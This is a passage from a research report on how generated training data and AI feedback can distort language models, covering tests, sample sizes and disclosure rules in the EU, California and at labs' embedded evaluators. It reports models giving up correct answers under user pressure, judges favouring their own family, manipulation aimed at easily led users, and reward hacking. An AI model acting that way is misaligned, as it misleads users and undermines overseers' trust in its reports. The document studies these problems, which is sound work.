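| Chatbot Arena, volunteers' votes | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People preferred the more agreeable answer somewhat more often, but often when the user was right. Cases where the user was wrong matter most for sycophancy. When users made invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points and HH-RLHF raters favored it by 3, while Community Alignment annotators favored the less agreeable answer by 2. The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the choice of raters explains only part of the difference.

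The Meta team didn't train models on these human preferences, so its figures can't be compared directly with the results for AI judges. A fair test would be to train the same assistant on human and AI verdicts about the same answers.

People also make mistakes that a better judge could avoid. In the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues, participants often counted a failed task as a success, although GPT-5.1 rated the agent even more generously. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to convince real people that wrong answers were right. A program that checks the booking database or runs the code can catch some of these errors, whether a person or a model made them.

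## How to test a training loop for distortion

The most direct test of whether a loop distorts a model is to train the model several times, varying only one part of the loop. This takes a lot of computing power and control over training. Easier tests need only finished models or a sample of the training text, but they provide weaker evidence about what caused any distortion.

### Retraining with one change

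A test can vary the share of generated text, the simulated user or the judge. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* is a good example of how to test the feedback loop, because only the simulator varied and the WildBench judges had no role in training. Naous and colleagues varied both the simulator and the source of the reward, which helps separate the effects of the two.

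A test of the data loop needs a control run that trains on human text for as long as the other runs train on generated text. The Gemma and code experiments had no such control. Each version also needs several runs, because two runs with identical data can differ by chance.

Using the same settings for every version seems fair but can decide which one wins. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small GPT-2 model on a public web dataset and on a copy with more duplicates removed. The original dataset gave better results at one learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and the copy did at a slightly higher rate. A simplified calculation for a single step shows how this can happen. With a learning rate of η, the loss on test text improves by about

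$$\text{improvement} \approx a\eta - b\eta^2$$

where *a* measures how well the training text matches the test text and *b* how badly a large step overshoots. Suppose *a* = 1 and *b* = 4 for human text, and *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 3 for generated text. At η = 0.1, human text is better, with an improvement of 0.06 against 0.05. At η = 0.25, human text brings no improvement, while generated text still brings 0.0125. With the best rate for each, human text is better again, by 0.063 to 0.053.

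Researchers should therefore tune the learning rate separately for each version. If that takes too much compute, Wang and colleagues suggest using a very low rate for all of them. Across 23 datasets, this made the rankings from a 125-million-parameter model agree closely with those from a carefully tuned billion-parameter model (rank correlation above 0.95).

Small models can still be a misleading guide to large ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that a change of data usually affects small and large models similarly, even when the large one uses 175 times as much computing power, but that the effects can differ when the small model is much smaller. Both results concern single training runs, and differences could build up over the generations of a loop.

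### Comparing checkpoints from each training stage

Some developers publish a copy of their model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training. Testing the checkpoints in order shows the stage at which a habit appeared, without the tester having to train a model.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues did this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (October 2026) with 13 checkpoints from five lines of open models. They asked multiple-choice questions and suggested a wrong option, either before the question or after the model had answered.

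A model changes its answer only if the suggestion outweighs its original preference, so the team measured the two separately. The lead compares the probability of the model's own answer with that of the suggested one, and the push is how much of the lead the suggestion removes:

$$\text{lead} = \ln \frac{P(\text{own answer})}{P(\text{suggested answer})}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{lead before} - \text{lead after}$$

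Suppose a model gives the right cause of a dense sourdough loaf a probability of 60% and a wrong cause 20%. The right cause's lead, the natural log of the ratio of the two probabilities, is 1.10. After the user suggests the wrong cause, the probabilities are 35% and 45%. The suggestion has pushed the lead down by 1.35, to −0.25, and changed the answer. If another model starts at 98% and 1%, a lead of 4.58, the same push leaves the right cause 25 times as likely as the wrong one. The second model's answer stays the same, although the suggestion had just as much influence.

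Yao and colleagues found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. Every base model they tested already moved toward a wrong answer suggested in the prompt, and moved further if the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training mostly preserved how the suggestions ranked. Across ten comparisons between suggestions, base and released models agreed on which suggestion moved the answer more in 196 of 200 cases.

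The later stages also made the models' leads two to 20 times as large. The models therefore changed their answers less often, even though the suggestions pushed them at least as hard. Counting only changed answers would have made the models look less sycophantic.

Merely mentioning an option had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement, so this kind of test needs a neutral sentence as a control, such as "One of the listed options is B."

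The tendency to give way in conversation appeared only after pretraining. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models mostly kept their correct answers. All post-trained models gave up more correct answers than their base models did at the same level of certainty. They gave way even more often when the user suggested a wrong alternative at this point, adopting it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question.

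In the Tülu 3 models, which start from Meta's Llama 3.1, this habit was strongest right after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. In the OLMo 2 models it grew with each stage. Preference training therefore can't be the only source of sycophancy. But there is little evidence about exactly which stage produces it, because only these two model lines have checkpoints between the base and released models. The conversation test also excludes OLMo 2's base model because it stopped answering with a letter.

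Comparing checkpoints can show which training stage introduced the habit, but not what in that stage caused it. Supervised fine-tuning might cause it through flattering examples written by people or by models, or just by teaching the model to do what the user wants. Separating these causes would require retraining without the suspected examples. The main results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two-turn conversations and single-letter answers, so they may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

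### Screening a corpus before training

Developers would rather detect a problem before they train. Detectors for single pages make many mistakes, but some of these average out over a large collection. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, introduced a score for whole collections in September 2026. It combines three features:

- Vocabulary: the share of a document's words that are distinct. This should be lower in generated text.
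- Rare word sequences: how steeply frequency falls from common sequences to rare ones, and where the tail ends. Generated text should have a thinner tail.
- Agreement between models: how much three small language models differ in how predictable they find a document. They should differ less on generated text.

If *f* is the list of feature values for a collection, and μ and Σ are the average and covariance of those values in human text from before chatbots, the score is

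$$s = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

This distance is measured in standard deviations and accounts for correlation between features. For example, if two features are both two standard deviations above normal, the distance is 2.8 if they are uncorrelated. If their correlation is 0.8, the distance is only 2.1, because the second shift adds little evidence.

Myakala and colleagues tested the score on text from four small models. A generated document scored higher than a clean one 81% to 97% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But each test used only 12 documents of each kind, and results from two random seeds differed by 5 to 15 points.

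The combined score may not be better than its simplest part. In a test with 36 collections, vocabulary alone correlated at 0.97 with the share of generated text, and the full score at 0.93. The rare-sequence feature was the weakest, with a correlation of 0.55 in a smaller rerun. The "generated" text in these tests came from repetitive handwritten templates, which are easy to recognize by vocabulary. Fluent text from a good model would be a fairer test of the other two features.

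The false alarm rate depends on how the developer sets the threshold. A simple method with a target of 5% flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic text. With a threshold set on a separate set of 100 clean documents, the rate was between 4% and 7% in all six subject areas, including news, where the simple method had flagged nothing. Most of that text came from templates, so real documents may vary more. Myakala and colleagues warn that the score could wrongly flag simple writing, including text by non-native speakers.

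SynthSentry requires clean reference text for each subject area. It can show at most that a collection differs from that reference, not that training on it would do harm. The team tried to test for harm by mixing eight invented facts into a collection that was 70% generated text, then fine-tuning a small model on it. The model still learned seven or eight of the facts, so the test produced no harm for filtering to undo. Removing the highest-scoring three quarters of the collection deleted some of the facts and made recall worse.

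The team also did not test text from several generations of a loop. The method may detect generated text, but there is no evidence that it can distinguish text that has been through one model from text that has been through five.

### Testing each generation on the same human material

To see what a model has forgotten, researchers can test every generation on the same human-written text or questions. The material should predate chatbots, stay out of the training data and have labels for how rare each item is. The main measure is how much more the loss *L* rises on rare items than on common ones between generation 1 and generation *g*:

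$$\text{extra loss in the tail} = (L^{\text{rare}}_g - L^{\text{rare}}_1) - (L^{\text{common}}_g - L^{\text{common}}_1)$$

Suppose the loss rises from 5.0 to 5.6 on rare items and from 2.0 to 2.1 on common ones. The increase is 0.5 larger on rare items, but averaging the loss over the whole text would largely hide this difference.

Scoring human text also takes much less computation than sampling answers until a rare one appears. If a model still mentions chlorinated tap water in one of every 1,000 answers about dense bread, researchers would need about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They can instead give the model a human-written sentence about tap water and calculate the sentence's probability in a single pass.

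This test can mislead in both directions. If the test material has leaked into later training data, the model will seem to have lost nothing. If language and events have moved on, a model trained on newer text may predict old text less well even if all its training data were human. A second set of recent text from known human writers helps to detect this. Commercial models also change in size, design and training method between versions, so the comparison can show a loss without showing that generated text caused it.

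### How many users a test needs

The tests that missed the manipulation of 2% of simulated users contained none of the clues that set it off. Even a test with the right mix of users can miss such behavior by chance. If an assistant misbehaves only with 2% of users, the probability that a random sample of 100 users contains none of them is

$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$$

| Share of users affected | Chance that 100 users include none | Users needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
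|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 2% | 13% | 149 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

The same calculation shows what a clean result means. If *n* independent trials produce no case, the highest rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. This gives approximately

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model doesn't misbehave in 100 trials, its true rate of misbehavior could still be about 3%, so the test can't rule out misbehavior with 2% of users. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no misbehavior.

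These numbers assume that the judge recognizes every case. If it misses half of them, a 2% rate looks like 1%, and the tester needs 299 users instead of 149. The trials must also be independent, so 100 conversations with one persona do not count as 100 users. Most importantly, the limit applies only to the population that the test users represent. If no simulated user is gullible, the test provides no evidence about gullible people, however many conversations it includes.

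Testers who suspect a particular trait can search for it more efficiently with paired conversations that differ only in one clue, such as a note describing the user as independent or gullible. Comparing the answers can reveal the behavior in a few trials, but this works only for traits that someone has thought to test.

### When the test repeats the training

An evaluation is circular when its users, judge or reference answers come from the same models used in training. Suppose a GPT model writes an assistant's training examples, plays its users and scores its answers. If GPT models also play the users, write the reference answers and score the responses in the test, a high score may only show that the assistant has adapted to GPT models.

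The same model often fills more than one role. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-4o plays the user and also judges the final answers, although it has reference answers to compare them with. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) requires the simulated user, the judge and the tested model to come from different families, but it uses the same Gemini model as the user and the main judge, and it also tests Gemini models. The paper repeats the scoring with a DeepSeek judge, which checks for bias in the judge but not in the simulated user.

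Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, measured a judge's preference for its own family on customer-service tasks. If $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the average scores from judges A and B, the bias is

$$\big[S_A(\text{A's family}) - S_B(\text{A's family})\big] - \big[S_A(\text{others}) - S_B(\text{others})\big]$$

The second bracket removes any difference in general strictness between the judges. With Claude Opus 4.8 as judge A and GPT-5.5 as judge B, the bias was 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. Some of this could come from GPT-5.5, which may have overrated the OpenAI models among the other agents.

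Family bias doesn't always appear. *VirtualCrime* (2026) compared four judges on the same 374 turns of simulated crimes and found no preference for models from their own company.

Rescoring old conversations with a new judge leaves the simulated user unchanged, so *Claw-Eval* (2026) replaced Claude as both judge and simulated user and reran the conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 still came first. With GPT-5.4 in both roles, GPT-5.4's own score fell by 13.1 points, less than the average drop of 25.0 for the other two models. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in both roles, Gemini's score fell by 7.9 points, more than the others' 5.2. Changing one role at a time would show which of them mattered.

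Testers can separate the roles by excluding judges made by the tested model's company, as *CoEval* (2026) does. Different judges then grade different models, so the tester must correct for differences in strictness. *UniClawBench* (2026) also hides the grading criteria and reference answers from the simulated user, which might otherwise give the agent hints.

A judge from another company may still be biased toward the assistant, because the judge's training data may include text from the model that wrote the assistant's examples. Li and colleagues found that a judge's bias toward models trained on its output grew with the share of generated text in their training data, with no clear threshold below which the bias disappeared. Telling the judge to avoid the bias didn't help. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples was the most effective remedy they tried, reducing one measure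 of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

Adding more judges doesn't help if they make the same mistakes. Bodhwani and colleagues compared pairs of agents whose true success rates differed by less than 10 points. Their best judge rated the worse agent higher in 27 of 87 pairs (31%), and averaging the scores of four judges gave the same error rate. When the difference was large, the main judge was wrong less than 1% of the time.

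It is better to give the judge evidence beyond the conversation. In the main comparison, 40% of conversations failed. The failure rate was 33% among those rated highly by a judge that saw only the conversation, and 20% among those rated highly by a judge that also saw the task and the agent's actions. Where possible, a program should check the outcome, and people or a program should supply the reference answers.

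### Trials with people

Trials with people can show whether a result from simulated users holds for real users. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries compare four versions of a Llama assistant without knowing which was which. They then had GPT-4o repeat the experiment in the role of each participant.

The simulation reproduced the overall ranking of the four versions but predicted individual choices poorly. It picked a participant's favorite 32% of the time when it held its own conversations and 40% when it read the participant's conversations. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favorite 69% of the time. A simulation may therefore be good enough to choose between clearly different models, but not to learn what a particular person wants.

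People can also reward the distortion that a test is meant to find. Participants most liked the two versions, out of four, that had been trained on human preferences. An AI grader rated these two half a point more sycophantic on a ten-point scale. The more sycophantic an answer was, the higher participants rated it, even after the researchers accounted for length. Longer answers also had an advantage in participants' first choice, where every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of picking an answer by 1.57.

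Satisfaction is also a poor guide to success. In Bodhwani and colleagues' study, three people rated 150 customer-service conversations with simulated customers. Of the 40 they rated as satisfying, 23 (57.5%) had failed to complete the customer's task, almost exactly the failure rate for all 150. A trial should therefore record both whether the task succeeded and whether people liked the assistant, as Zhou and colleagues did.

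Human trials are often too small to compare groups of users. Most groups in the study by Seshadri and colleagues had about 160 conversations. At that size, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, or more if the same person's conversations tend to have similar results. A 5-point gap between two groups could easily be due to chance.

### An illustrative study of both loops

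The following design is an illustration, and nobody has run it. It uses the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public.

For the data loop, researchers collect a million human-written documents from before November 2022 and add 2,000 invented facts. Half of the facts are rare, appearing in 20 documents each, and half are common, appearing in 200. Every training run starts from the same base model and uses the same number of tokens:

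| Arm | Training text | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The original documents, read twice | 5 |
| Replace | The previous model's documents, read twice | 5 chains of 5 generations |
| Mixed | The original documents and the previous model's, each read once | 5 chains of 5 generations |

The five models in the human arm write the first generated documents for the chains. The researchers tune the learning rate for each arm and use a separate random seed for every document. They test each model with one multiple-choice question per fact. A pilot must first show that models in the human arm learn most of the rare facts, since later models can't lose facts that these models never learned. If the differences between matched runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, five chains give a margin of error of 3.7 points.

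All feedback-loop runs start from Olmo 3's published supervised fine-tuning checkpoint. Half of the training conversations are writing tasks, and in the other half the user holds a false belief. A note describes 2% of the users as easily led. Four arms of five runs each combine two simulators with two rewards. The simulator is a Qwen model that either follows a prompt or has been fine-tuned on human messages. The reward is a Qwen judge's estimate of the user's satisfaction, either alone or with a fact check that gives zero points for endorsing the false belief.

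The main test uses 2,000 new false claims written by people, each with a verified correct answer. Every assistant answers each claim twice, once with a note that the user is independent and once with a note that the user is easily led. A judge model from a company other than Qwen's developer decides only whether each reply agrees with the claim, and people label 500 replies to measure the judge's errors. With ten runs for each reward and a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the margin of error for the difference between two rewards is 1.9 points, small enough to detect a gap like the 2.9 points Meta's researchers found between opposing rubrics.

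Finally, 300 people compare assistants trained with the two simulators, both with the fact check. Each person makes five blind choices on writing tasks. Detecting a 55% win rate with 80% probability takes about 780 independent choices, or roughly 1,100 if choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.1. Collecting 1,100 choices requires 220 people, and the other 80 allow for differences between training runs. Each person also uses each assistant for two tasks with checkable answers. This gives 600 attempts per simulator, enough to detect a difference in success rate of about 8 percentage points.

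The researchers publish the following criteria before training begins. All intervals are 95% confidence intervals, and a result is inconclusive if its interval includes the threshold.

| Hypothesis | Measure | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing human text erases rare facts first | Fall in accuracy on rare facts minus fall on common facts, replace arm against human arm, generation 5 | Interval entirely below 5 points |
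| Keeping the human text prevents the loss | Fall in accuracy on rare facts, mixed arm against human arm, generation 5 | Interval entirely above 5 points |
| Rewarding approval alone increases sycophancy | Agreement with false claims, judge alone minus judge with fact check | Interval entirely below 3 points |
| Rewarding approval alone teaches the assistant to target easily led users | Change in agreement when only the note about the user changes, judge-alone arms | Interval entirely below 3 points |
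| A simulator trained on human messages produces a better assistant for people | Win rate in blind choices, and success on checkable tasks | Win-rate interval entirely below 55%, or a fall in success whose interval excludes zero |

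## What outsiders can see of these loops

Researchers can run controlled tests on Olmo 3 because its makers publish the training data and intermediate checkpoints. For most commercial models, outsiders depend on what the developer chooses or is legally required to disclose. The European Union and California now require some information about generated training data. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began letting outside evaluators examine unpublished material.

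### The European form

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, including an open-source one, to publish a summary of its training content. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage of training from pretraining to alignment.

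The form's section on synthetic data covers training a model "directly on the outputs of another AI model", such as through distillation or AI feedback in reinforcement learning. The provider must state whether it used such data and name any models on the market that generated it. It must also provide information about any other models that did, including its own unreleased ones.

Because the form mentions AI feedback, it covers AI judges, at least when their verdicts train the model. It doesn't mention simulated users, so whether it covers them is less clear. If an assistant learns to imitate whole simulated conversations, as the Muse Glimmer agent did, those conversations are clearly generated data. In reinforcement learning, however, the assistant usually learns from its own replies and their scores, and the simulated user only influences where the conversation goes. A provider could argue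 that this isn't training directly on the simulator's output.

Saved rollouts should count as synthetic data because an earlier model generated them. But the provider doesn't have to disclose that they came from reinforcement learning, or which reward selected them. A reader couldn't have learned from the form how goblins got into GPT-5.5's training data.

The synthetic data section doesn't cover machine-written web pages, because the provider didn't create them. For pages it crawled itself, the provider must give the crawl dates and list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, but it doesn't have to estimate how much of the text is machine-written. The section also excludes AI models that clean or enrich data, so a quality classifier like Olmo 3's doesn't have to appear there, even though it can change how much of the training text is machine-written.

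The form gives almost no information about how much of each kind of data a provider used. For text, the provider picks one of three sizes for the whole training set: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The Commission decided not to require the exact mix of sources, to protect trade secrets. Two providers could therefore give identical answers even if one trained on 1% generated text and the other on 60%.

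The obligation took effect on August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. According to the Commission's notice, its AI Office, which can order corrections, begins enforcement on August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

OpenAI has published a completed form for GPT-6 Astra. The Commission's form asks whether the company has licensed data commercially and offers only "yes" and "no", but OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked it. It explained that it enters into broad partnerships that may include access to non-public content, so outsiders may not be able to tell from the form whether it licensed data commercially.

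### California's law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It applies to developers who offer a generative AI system to the public in California, free or paid, if they released or substantially modified it on or after January 1, 2022. It exempts systems that serve only security, aircraft operation or federal defense.

California's AB 2013 requires developers to post 12 items of information on their websites, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024). The last item is whether the developer used synthetic data generation. Developers can choose whether to explain why they needed the data, and they don't have to name the models that generated it.

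The law defines synthetic data generation as a process that uses "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. Rephrased web pages fit this definition well. A simulated user that works only from a prompt fits less well because it has no obvious seed data, and a judge that gives only a score fits even less well. The law itself does not specify a fine.

| Information | EU form | California law |
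|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer used generated data | Required | Required |
| Which models wrote it | Names if on the market, otherwise a description | Not required |
| How much of the data they wrote | Not required | Not required |
| AI judge | Covered as AI feedback | Not mentioned |
| Simulated user | Not mentioned, but covered if the model imitates the conversations | Not mentioned |
| Filters | Mainly for illegal content and copyright opt-outs | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why |
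| Dates | Latest collection date and crawl period | Collection period and first use |

### What developers report

Developers can publish more than the law requires, but few do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items. Twelve of these concern how a company acquired its data, including its five main sources of synthetic data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

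Part of that fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) uses stricter criteria for several items and adds four companies, two of which, xAI and Midjourney, tied for the lowest score, 14. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had released before. The index is already dated, since it covers models such as Claude 4 and o3.

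Developers can publish a model's parameters without publishing its data. Among developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

The difference is clearest when developers describe the same items:

- **Sources.** The Olmo 3 team lists individual datasets and marks the synthetic ones. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini names three broad groups: public internet data, data from partners, and data from users, human trainers and researchers. That description doesn't mention text written by models. It earned no points for data acquisition methods in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.
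- **Amounts.** The Olmo 3 team reports how many midtraining tokens each source supplied, so readers can calculate the synthetic share. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI describes a text-only pretraining dataset with trillions of tokens.
- **Generating models.** The Olmo 3 team names GPT-4.1, o4-mini and others, so researchers can test those models for a habit that appears in Olmo.
- **Simulated users.** The Muse Glimmer report describes the personas and mock tools behind its simulated conversations, which is more than either law requires.

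OpenAI's account of the goblin habit shows that a company can also trace a reward's effect through its own data. But the account was voluntary, covered only one habit, and was published only after users had noticed something wrong.

Even in a fully open release, the Olmo 3 team can't publish the data GPT-4.1 was trained on, though it can publish the text that GPT-4.1 generated for the project.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

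Some developers now show unpublished material to selected outsiders. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information, including information about training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine this information and publish their conclusions.

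This arrangement covers training, at least in principle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September that evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the promise and doubts its value, because METR's staff have social ties to AI companies and Anthropic can revoke the staff's access.

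METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first major assessment of this kind, covers how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It doesn't show whether generated data or AI feedback had distorted a model, but it does show how the publishing rules work. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can redact non-public information, and here it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and explain which findings depended on the redacted evidence.

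Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under earlier terms that would have let Anthropic block the review completely. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report. Evaluators with deeper access see more that a company wants to keep secret, so better access can lead to a report with more gaps.

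### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations on November 16, 2026. Each organization has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic. The terms below come from the companies' announcements, several of which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Organization | Subject | Access relevant to training |
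|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers, and whether training encourages it | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to training |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, rollouts, monitoring records |
| Transluce | Whether internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Internal tests, transcripts from training and evaluation |
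| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals |

METR's access to rollouts is the most useful for studying the feedback loop. With rollouts and their scores, an evaluator could check whether a reward favors flattery or a particular phrase, as OpenAI did with "goblin". But none of the announced assessments aims to measure what share of the training text came from models, or how closely simulated users resemble people.

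The evaluators can publish their findings, within limits. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, and Transluce will disclose which requests for further access OpenAI declined. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September.

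In December, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's project and that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. Many safety researchers had already told NPR that the program fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Still, the access fills a gap. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release misses problems that arise earlier in development. This also applies to training loops, because tests of a finished model can show that it flatters people, but not whether it learned to do so from a simulated user, a judge or human ratings.

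### What a useful disclosure would contain

Some of the items researchers need already appear in a law, the transparency index or a published proposal. The rest follow from the experiments in earlier sections.

| Item | Origin | What it would let researchers test |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources of generated data | Wan and colleagues | Whether one source introduced a habit |
| Models that wrote the data | EU form; Gisler and colleagues | Whether those models share an unwanted trait |
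| Generated share at each training stage | Experiments on mixing real and generated data | Whether an experiment resembles commercial practice |
| Filters and what they reject | Wan and colleagues, for data processing in general | Whether a filter favors machine-written text |
| Simulator and judge, with prompts and rubrics | Berkeley simulator study; preference leakage study | Whether replacing either one changes the assistant |
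| Results with people beside simulated results | Customer-service studies | How large the sim-to-real gap is, and for whom |
| Reuse of rollouts in later models | OpenAI's account of the goblin habit | Whether a rewarded habit passes to the next model |

The share of generated text is informative only when broken down by training stage, because a single total would hide where generated text could have the most influence. Olmo 3's midtraining data includes 57 billion tokens from synthetic sources, which are about 1% of all its pretraining and midtraining tokens but 57% of its midtraining tokens.

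The items are also more useful together. Outsiders need the names of both the judge and the model that wrote the fine-tuning data to see whether the two are related, as they were in the preference leakage experiments. They can then choose an unrelated judge for their own tests.

Developers who report results from tests with people should include the number of participants, their languages and the tasks. Otherwise a developer could report that people preferred the new assistant without revealing that the only participants were a few English speakers doing writing tasks.

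### Trade secrets and imitators

The main objection to disclosure is that this information helps make a model competitive. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a person familiar with past dealings with the labs said that what the labs consider intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to judging risk. The overlap is especially large here because the choice of judge, filter and data mix is part of the training recipe and may also distort the model.

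Open Future (2024) argued during the drafting of the European rules that trade secrets shouldn't be a blanket reason to withhold information about training data. Developers could report ranges instead of exact figures, stating whether generated text made up less than 1%, 1% to 10%, 10% to 50% or more than half of the tokens at each training stage. Researchers could then design experiments with realistic proportions, while competitors would learn little about which data to generate or how.

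Prompts, rubrics and rollouts would be much more useful to imitators. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to avoid the risk of speeding up other AI developers. Developers could sensibly publish the ranges and model names and show the detailed material only to evaluators. The evaluators could then publish limited facts, such as that the judge and the data writer came from the same model family, without revealing the rubric.

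Private access can't replace publication entirely, though. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, so outsiders need to see the evidence as well as an evaluator's judgment. Cotra was writing about loss of control, but the same problem applies to training loops because nobody has established a generally safe share of generated text or an acceptable sim-to-real gap. An evaluator's statement that a pipeline is "sound" would therefore be less useful than a few published measurements. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) likewise argues that private disclosure alone can't create the trust that public transparency does.

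### Unknown origins and cost

Nobody knows exactly how much of a developer's web data is machine-written, but developers can report the crawl dates, the detector they used, its error rates and the estimated machine-written share after filtering. They should report this estimate separately from the amount of text they generated themselves, which they can record exactly.

Crawl dates would let outsiders distinguish between a developer that used mostly pages collected before ChatGPT's release and one that used only 2026 snapshots, but they would be a poor substitute for testing the final dataset.

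Cost is a weaker objection to disclosure for data that developers generate on purpose, since they choose the model and can label its output as they save it. Reconstructing old records is harder, so the European rules let providers of models released before August 2025 leave gaps if they explain why filling them would take disproportionate effort. IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the transparency index, which shows that a company can report in detail and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to other businesses and may face different pressures than a consumer chatbot company does.

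Trials with people cost more than keeping records. The Berkeley simulator study needed 283 participants to compare a few versions of one assistant. A large developer could easily afford a trial of that size, but a university team might not. The European form already requires small companies to list fewer web domains than large ones, and a disclosure rule could make a similar exception for human trials.
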